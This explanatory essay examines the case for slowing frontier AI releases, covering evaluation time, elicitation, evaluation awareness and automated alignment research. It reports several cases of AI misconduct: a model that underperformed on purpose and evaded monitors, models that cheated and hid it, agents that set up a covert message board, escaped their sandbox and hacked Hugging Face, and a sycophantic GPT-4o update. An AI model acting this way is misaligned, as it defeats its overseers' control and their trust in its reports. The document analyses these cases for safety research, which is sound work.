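# Slowing AI model releases so that each generation can be studied before the next

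## What pacing means and how the argument runs

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth or release of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had postponed the start of its next training run from November to January, as CNA reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had asked the whole industry to accept shared capability limits that developers would exceed only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

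Both companies build frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Advocates of pacing argue that such companies should study each generation of models for longer before they release the next one or start to build it. A generation is a model that is clearly more capable than the developer's previous one, together with its variants. Much of the disagreement is about when in a model's life to add the extra time.

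### From pretraining to general release

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that this stage alone can take months and occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. A company can place a delay before pretraining begins, as Anthropic did in November. The new model does not exist yet, so nobody can steal or misuse it, but researchers can study only its predecessors.

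Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or proving a theorem and is rewarded for doing them well, which makes the successful behaviour more likely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 that pretraining creates capabilities that are hard to predict, and later techniques bring them out. This later work is usually called elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. A delay can also be placed at the RL stage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe, before any RL run that it expects to raise capability substantially, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

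RL matters a good deal for pacing. The newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of the company's progress then came from later stages. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Even so, a rule that delayed only pretraining would probably have slowed OpenAI very little in those years.

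Company staff and outside groups then test the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for bad conduct, such as cheating on a task. The results depend on elicitation, since a test without the right tools understates what the model can do. They also depend on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. A third factor is monitorability, or how well people or automated systems can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. A company that wants more time can test for longer. Amodei would go further and let regulators block a model after mandatory outside tests, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

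Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, such as when employees write code with it or researchers use it to work on its successor. If AI systems come to do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same, the result is recursive self-improvement. A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which nobody may use a new model for a stated purpose, and it can apply to internal deployment. CNA reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for research that would advance later models. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to the developer close to that of an employee, could check whether the company keeps to it.

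Customers get access last. In a restricted release, the developer gives a few users the model or a limited version of it. In a general release, it makes the model available to any customer or member of the public. The developer can wait as long as it likes between the two. After general release, a company that runs the model on its own computers can still add filters or withdraw it, but a company that has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model operates, cannot recall the copies.

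Any of these delays can depend on a capability threshold instead of a fixed period. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability beyond which a developer must show that stated safeguards work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability.

The choice of point decides which generation researchers can study during the delay, and which work goes on regardless.

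| Where the delay falls | What researchers can study meanwhile | What can continue at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Earlier generations only | RL on existing models, and releases of every kind |
| Before a large RL run | The pretrained model, without the skills that RL would add | Pretraining of other models |
| Before internal deployment | The trained model, in tests | Research with older models, and their sale |
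| Before use in research on a successor | The trained model, in tests and in other internal work | Research on the successor with older models |
| Before general release | The trained model, in internal and restricted use | All work on the successor |

### Four measures that people confuse

Staged release means giving a few users access to a model first, or releasing a limited version, then widening access as the developer finds and fixes problems. OpenAI made the term familiar in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in increasingly large versions over nine months. Staged release controls how one model reaches the public but puts no limit on the next, so a company can release a model in careful stages while training its successor as fast as its chips allow.

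Release cadence is how often a developer, or the industry, puts out new models, and it can slow without progress slowing. Suppose that capability grows by 12 points a year on some index. Each release adds one point if a developer releases monthly, or six points if it releases twice a year, and capability reaches the same level by the end of the year. The slower cadence gives everyone more time with each model but makes the jump to the next one bigger.

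Slower growth of capability would lower the 12 itself. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested early on that leading developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Slower growth is also the core of what Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asks for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and that this does not mean halting training or technical progress.

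A pause is a complete but temporary stop to a specified activity, such as training or release. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models by the end of November, although it had released updates to its existing Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September. Neither company gave up developing AI, and the heads of both call their policy pacing. A short pause in one activity can be a tool of pacing, while a pause in all frontier development is an alternative to it, one that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called "both infeasible and undesirable". Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety, compared pausing to braking a car and pacing to declining to strap on a rocket engine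 that the driver cannot switch off, in a comment that thezvi reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

### Two hard cases

If a company withholds a new model from the public for six months while its own staff use it every day, it is pacing its releases but not the growth of capability. That growth may even speed up if staff use the model to help build its successor. To pace capability too, the company would have to restrict the model's use in research or slow the successor in some other way. Release dates alone therefore don't show whether capability growth has slowed. Outside researchers also fall further behind, because by the time they get the model, the company may be using a better one internally. Daily use by employees does reveal faults that tests miss, but employees are a narrow group with similar tasks.

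Real cases are hard to classify from outside for the same reason. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches commentary on Anthropic's announcements, reports that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up a good part of a lead of several months. That is evidence of a commercial sacrifice, but how far the wait slowed the next model depends on what Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos in those months, which outsiders can't tell from release dates.

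Such cases may also become common. In a comment that thezvi also reprinted, the economist Samuel Hammond ran a simple linear regression on the industry's release cadence and projected roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. He left open whether a daily cadence makes sense, and he suspected that developers would by then keep new models private by default. A straight-line fit is a weak basis for the date, but if he is right about the privacy, anyone who counts public releases will learn very little about the pace of development.

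A company that released a model every month, each half a point higher on the index above, would advance six points a year, half as fast as either developer in the earlier example. It would meet the definition of pacing because its growth is slow, even though it releases often. Each model would also resemble the last, so testers could reuse most of what they know.

A company could release models in steps so small that none counts as a new generation, even though together they add up to one. A rule that required a long study of each generation would then never apply to that company. The rule would have to be based on the capability gained since the last thorough study instead of the difference between each model and the one before.

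A model's abilities can also jump after a small step on an index. OpenAI tracks pretraining by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). In his essay, Pachocki puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 on a logarithmic version of this scale. Powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 brought what he called groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He wrote that it had not been clear beforehand that those scores would bring those abilities. Small monthly steps are therefore a safe form of pacing only if somebody checks what each step has changed.

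### The argument in four premises

The case for studying each generation longer rests on four claims:

1. Some important properties of a model appear only with time and use.
2. The present cadence leaves too little time to find them.
3. What researchers learn from one generation makes the next one safer.
4. Developers and governments can arrange the delay so that it costs less than it gains.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If tests before release caught every important problem, researchers would learn nothing more of importance by waiting longer. And if lessons from one generation did not apply to the next, a delay would only postpone the same dangers.

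An episode at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrates the first premise and its limits. According to thezvi, OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and this came to light only after OpenAI's agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. An important fact about how the models worked together had gone unnoticed for months, but more time would have helped only if somebody had been looking in the right place.

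The most direct evidence for the second premise concerns speed. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as WSOC-TV reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Hammond argued that the slow pace of human research used to give people time between releases to probe a new model and strengthen their defences, and that automated research will remove that time. Faster progress alone does not prove that the time is too short, because AI could speed up safety work too. Pachocki expects it to, though probably not enough to allow the full acceleration he thinks possible in pretraining.

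The third premise has not always seemed plausible, even to people who now rely on it. Amodei wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. He thinks today's models are worth studying closely, and that an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He runs an AI company, and he offers no measurement to support this judgement. Pachocki's essay gives a reason to doubt it, because he expects evaluation awareness to increase and the main current methods of auditing alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and human intentions) to work less well on more capable models. Some of what researchers learn from one generation may therefore be out of date when the next arrives.

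The fourth premise depends on whether rivals also delay. A company that delays alone may lose customers and, with them, its influence on the industry. It loses much less if its rivals must delay too. Anews reported that OpenAI cited the competitive harm from its September pause as a reason for common standards. The same six-week delay could therefore be worthwhile under an agreement but not for a company acting alone.

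People who accept some of these premises and reject others reach quite different conclusions. Amodei and Altman favour pacing, as does the policy writer Dean Ball, who told readers that he wants a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Senator Bernie Sanders and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving want a full stop, and Irving thinks the danger is now great enough for a company to stop even if it must do so alone, according to thezvi. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the classic statement of the case for frequent small releases, accepts that people learn about models by using them and concludes that developers should release successive models so that society can adjust gradually. President Donald Trump opposes any slowdown, saying that AI does not need one and that it would endanger the American lead over China, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της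 επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*.

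## What testing before release misses, and how little time it gets

The first two premises concern what developers can find out about a model and how long that takes. Extra days of testing help far more with some kinds of problems than with others.

### Failures too rare to show up in tests

If testers run a model 10,000 times and never see it delete a user's files without permission, they still can't conclude that it never will. If the chance of failure in any one run is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out any p that would make that record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 300 failures a day at a million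 runs a day.

The 300 is a ceiling, and the true number may be zero, but 10,000 test runs can't reliably distinguish zero from a small number of daily failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in those tests, yet it would occur about ten times a day after release. Testers would need three million clean runs to lower the ceiling to one failure a day. At a million runs a day, customers complete their first 10,000 in under 15 minutes. A million a day is a modest figure for a popular product, since ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

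The rule holds only if the runs are independent, the chance of failure is the same in testing as in use, and testers recognise every failure they see. All three conditions are doubtful for AI models. Testers often start many runs from the same few hundred prompts, so 10,000 runs may give only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. Users think of tasks that testers did not, and some try to make the model misbehave. Failure rates also depend on the setting. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI found its unreleased models' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran them with the software and instructions of consumer ChatGPT. In that comparison the models behaved worse in the test setting, but with another model or another fault the reverse could be true.

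Rare failures are a weaker argument for delay than they first appear, because a developer with enough chips can do more test runs in parallel without taking more weeks. It takes longer to write tasks that resemble real use and to check what the model did in each.

### Abilities that people bring out later

Users and outside programmers keep learning how to get more out of a model after its release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore suggests testing a model again when its developer connects it to new tools, such as web search, or lets customers train it further. It also suggests retesting after advances elsewhere, such as a new program that turns existing models into better agents (systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves) without changing the models.

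They can also let it work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of doing so in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Inference compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task, and the researchers, most of them at AISI, counted it in tokens. They took six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026 and allowed them 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. When a model ran short of working memory, it summarised its earlier steps and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the attempts the researchers told it whether each answer was right.

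The gains depended on the subject. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, raising the usual budget of one million tokens to ten million added almost 12 percentage points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, rose by about the same amount when the budget went from 64,000 tokens to five million. The extra tokens added 0.3 and 1.3 points on two software benchmarks, and scores on a medical benchmark barely changed. The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

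Hacking was among the subjects where the budget mattered most. The researchers drew on earlier AISI data for ten models that tried to break into practice systems and retrieve a hidden string of text. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The models were told after each attempt whether it had succeeded. Many users can't give that feedback, but a real attacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked.

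In the same study, the two oldest models levelled off early on FrontierMath, while the later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, making the improvement between generations look smaller than it is.

This evidence has mixed implications for the first premise. A developer could find some of what is now discovered after release by spending more on tests beforehand, and the only delay would be the time the tests take to run. But however much it spends, it can't test with tools that outsiders have not yet invented.

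### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because a model that behaves well in a test may be well behaved, or it may have recognised the test. More runs of the same kind can't show which is true if the model can tell all of them from real work.

In a September 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, was concerned that the model's low rate of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being tested, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and observed that the model reasoned a good deal about the test environment. OpenAI found in adversarial testing that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, could deliberately underperform and evade monitors built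 to catch this, according to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks and concealed misconduct. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed, since a company that catches overt faults would probably catch worse ones. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR added that testers can't check for this in a traditional evaluation before release, which gives them no deep access to the developer's internal systems. Researchers need records of how a model behaves in ordinary work, and these take time to accumulate.

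### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

A model is sycophantic when it pleases users at the expense of honesty or their interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

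OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before releasing a model update. Its standard evaluations of behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also compared the reactions of a small number of users who had the update with those of users who had the old version, and the users with the update seemed to like it. None of the tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable results and released the update.

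OpenAI had made several changes to training, each of which looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The episode supports the first premise, since general use exposed within days a fault that the tests had missed. But a longer trial of the same kind might not have caught it, because the company was measuring whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reproduces a passage in which OpenAI also conceded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Studying those changes does take time. Following up the expert testers' doubts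 also needed time, and nobody turned those doubts into a measurement before the release.

### Agents that found one another

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved a property that tests of a single agent would probably have missed. OpenAI understood the importance of its agents' shared message board only after the attack, although its later reports show that some staff had seen signs of it weeks before.

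OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent left a note in an internal software store asking other agents for a missing file. This happened during reinforcement learning on research models that the company did not intend to release. In late May a team saw an agent using the store as a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they were supposed to be cut off from it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to the message board, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

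In early July the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI's security team repaired and rebuilt it, which unintentionally erased the board, and the tests resumed. The people in charge of the repair did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. By 8 July agents had made a new board, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July.

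Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used the board. They divided up the work and adopted one another's goals, and OpenAI believes this behaviour began as a spillover from training in which it wanted agents to cooperate. Other conditions also contributed. The agents that drove the incident used very large amounts of reasoning, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. None of these conditions would have been present in a short test of one agent on a solvable task.

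The incident also shows that evaluation awareness can make models behave worse, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better than normal when it recognises a test. Most of the agents had already got the answer by cheating, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer, though OpenAI's grader made no such check.

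It is unclear how much a longer study would have helped. Evidence kept growing during the almost two months between the first message and the attack, but nobody put it together. When OpenAI later searched its training records with improved monitors, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* called this the most uncomfortable finding in the report.

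Outside testing offered little protection either. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day before the alert, and listed OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use among the encouraging signs. But a different, internal model did most of the damage. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that even after the attack, OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That excluded the missed signals of May and June.

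### How long evaluators need and how long they get

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, testers can try standard prompts, run public benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses. But they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build special software for it or repeat tests that went wrong.

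Developers have often given evaluators less time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the testing periods stated in evaluators' reports and in system cards, where developers describe their tests of a model. The list calls for some caution because miclchen compiled it with the help of an AI model and checked only part of it. It also omits evaluations whose length nobody has published.

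| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Period reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
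| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

Only GPT-5 comes close to the European standard. METR received access to it four weeks before release, which is 20 business days if METR kept that access until the release. At the other extreme, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time.

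Evaluators may spend the days they get testing an unfinished version of the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not properly test GPT-5.5's final protections against users who wanted help with hacking, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that they worked. Extra time can make this problem worse if the developer keeps changing the model while outsiders study it. Some evaluators get no access at all. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic did not give AISI the model before its launch in September 2026, although it did give it to similar American organisations. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra around the same time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

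Complaints about shrinking test periods go back at least to April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers. One evaluator told the newspaper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a second-hand summary, gives the test periods as more than six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and less than a week for o3. The o3 figure can't apply to every tester, since METR worked on that model for about three weeks. METR still considered that short and expected that more elicitation would have raised the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Later that year METR got longer access to GPT-5, so test periods have not shrunk with every new model.

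Releases have come closer together. McFadyen and colleagues date Claude Opus 4 to May 2025 and Opus 4.5 to November, six months apart, not counting minor updates. The dates of the next five Opus models come from miclchen, All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026).

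| Model | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |

The average gap is 60 days, and Anthropic released Sonnet, Fable and Mythos models in between. OpenAI moved at a similar speed, releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, along with several versions specialised for programming.

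An evaluation of 20 business days fits within a 60-day interval between releases, so the release schedule alone doesn't explain why AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6. With planning, a developer could give outsiders a nearly finished model four weeks before release and still release six models a year. For the European standard, the second premise is true because of how developers have divided up their time, and they could correct much of the problem without releasing models less often.

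Sixty days is too short for other purposes. It took about that long for anyone at OpenAI to understand what the message board meant. Sixty days also leaves little time to study a model in use before customers move on. Vercel, which routes developers' requests to AI models, found that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and that a model's half-life is about six weeks, according to TechRadar. Vercel's data cover only its own customers, who can switch models easily, so the public may stay with a model longer.

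Evaluators are also running out of suitable tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how METR counted cheating, which it detected more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. If cheating counted as failure, the horizon was about 11 hours (plausible range 5 to 40). If METR excluded those attempts, it was 71 hours (13 to 11,400). If cheating counted as success, it exceeded 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

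METR needs longer tasks that are harder to cheat on, and someone has to write them and measure how long people take to do them, so another month with the same tasks would not have settled the matter. Anthropic had a similar problem with Opus 4.6. As thezvi pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model reached the top of the company's tests of hacking ability only two months after Opus 4.5. When models outgrow tests this quickly, having time to build new ones matters as much as having time to run them.

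### Better methods or more days

Critics of delay can argue, with good evidence, that OpenAI lacked the right checks in both of its failures and that another month with the old ones would have changed little. A test for sycophancy might have stopped the GPT-4o update in an afternoon. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI ran an automatic review system on records of the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In METR's work on GPT-5, an AI system that read the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence in the results, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

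Better access can also partly make up for short testing time. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words need fewer samples to reach a reliable estimate. But they add that testers typically need more time to use deeper access, and that one kind of access can't fully replace another. METR's work on GPT-5, for example, combined new methods with the longest access on miclchen's list for recent models, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the methods alone.

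Timing is a bigger problem for the critics. OpenAI added a sycophancy test to its release process after users had found the problem, and it used hindsight to improve its monitors for the Hugging Face investigation. Developers often learn which test they need by watching a model for a while and noticing something odd. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that outside researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

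The objection does count against any rule that only sets a number of days. Testers who spend an extra month repeating old tests will tighten the bound on rare failures but learn little else. They learn much more if they spend the month following up a colleague's unease or a strange message in a log. This has to be someone's job, either on the developer's staff or as an embedded evaluator. A better method may itself require a wait. For example, the alignment evaluation that OpenAI introduced after the incident can block a model from internal use.

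### Releases that seem too small to study

Some AI safety writers doubt that most releases warrant a long study. Writing about staged release when models were less capable than today's, they argued that few releases advance the frontier by much and that a small advance hardly needs to be introduced gradually. They accepted that this would change once a small advance could enable catastrophic misuse. They also accepted that staged release matters more when a developer's tests and protections are poor, and thought that no developer yet did very well at everything besides staged release. Others replied that the argument holds only if a model can do little more than its predecessors and has no unrepaired weaknesses that broader testing would find. In their view, it does not justify immediately publishing a leading model's weights.

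Anthropic's judgements give the objection some support. The company concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance its capability frontier and that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it already sold. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), dated 30 June. But it called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained. If those judgements are right, months of study for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 would have tied up scarce evaluators when they were most needed to study Mythos 5.

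However, the judgements rest on tests before release and share their limits. They also concern capability, and a model can become riskier without becoming more capable. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Sonnet 5 as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. The GPT-4o update was a small step in ability. OpenAI did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but wrote afterwards that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

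A rule about releases would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI described as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and never planned to release. Benchmark scores alone are therefore a poor guide to which models need a long study. A new reward signal, a much higher limit on reasoning or a new way for agents to communicate can each justify a long study, even when scores have hardly changed and nobody outside the company will ever use the model.

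## Whether studying one generation makes the next safer

In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About 31,800 people have signed it. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that other AI research could continue, as could the use of products already on the market. Amodei thinks the question was always what developers would do with the extra time. He compares alignment research on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

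The contrast is probably too sharp. Some people who worried about AI in 2023 thought models had just become strong enough for useful experiments on deception, though they too were unsure whether a six-month pause would help then. But researchers have far more to study in models that work for hours with real tools than they had in GPT-4.

Amodei proposes four uses for the time, which The Indian Express lists as operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) explains each of them. Operational excellence covers monitoring, the sandboxes that confine a model, and faults in training data and environments. Alignment means training models to behave well. Interpretability researchers try to see what happens inside a model, much as a brain scan shows activity in a brain. Testing needs a wider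 range of evaluations because more capable models are better at appearing aligned while hiding problems.

Operational lessons should carry over best to the next generation, since they concern the company's own systems, and any model in a sandbox can use a hole in it. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents' message board meant. On 20 September an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline got around the restrictions through a weakness in DNS (the internet's address system) and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two events differ too much to compare strictly, but OpenAI had clearly become better at noticing trouble, although it had not yet learned to keep its agents offline.

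The other three uses depend more on the particular model. Interpretability researchers have to repeat part of their work whenever training produces a new set of weights, and tests become less useful as models grow too capable for them or learn to recognise them. There is some experimental evidence on alignment training.

### An experiment with automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct known faults in other models. Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow, and Kirchner works at the company. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, social bias and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault they picked a small model with published weights and roughly two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers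 in a model).

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any result. It would then train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and share the score with the other agents. A monitor rejected any method that used test data or imitated a stronger model. The ban on imitation makes the results more relevant to future generations, because the developer of the most capable model has no stronger one to copy.

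The researchers scored each method by the share of the possible improvement that training achieved on a benchmark, or (new result − old result) / (1 − old result), where 1 is a perfect result. A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have achieved half the possible improvement. They then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark showed no improvement.

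For all ten faults, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost all simulated conversations meant to provoke it. But the improvements were partial. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

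The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

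In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks). Sonnet could create training data but not invent training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in around 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, so the 65% was not all due to Sonnet's work.

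Even this experiment is only indirect evidence about later generations. Sonnet 5 helped to correct Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model whose faults the researchers already knew. The two models are contemporaries, since Anthropic published Sonnet 5's system card a month after releasing Opus 4.8. The researchers also did not test whether the corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a serious gap because developers now get much of their progress from that stage.

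All ten faults also had tests before the agents started, whereas a developer in spring 2026 would probably have had no benchmark for agents that set up a shared message board. When agents trained against only one benchmark, their methods did not work elsewhere. A company that turns an incident into a single test may therefore teach its next model little beyond how to pass that test.

### Three versions of Astra

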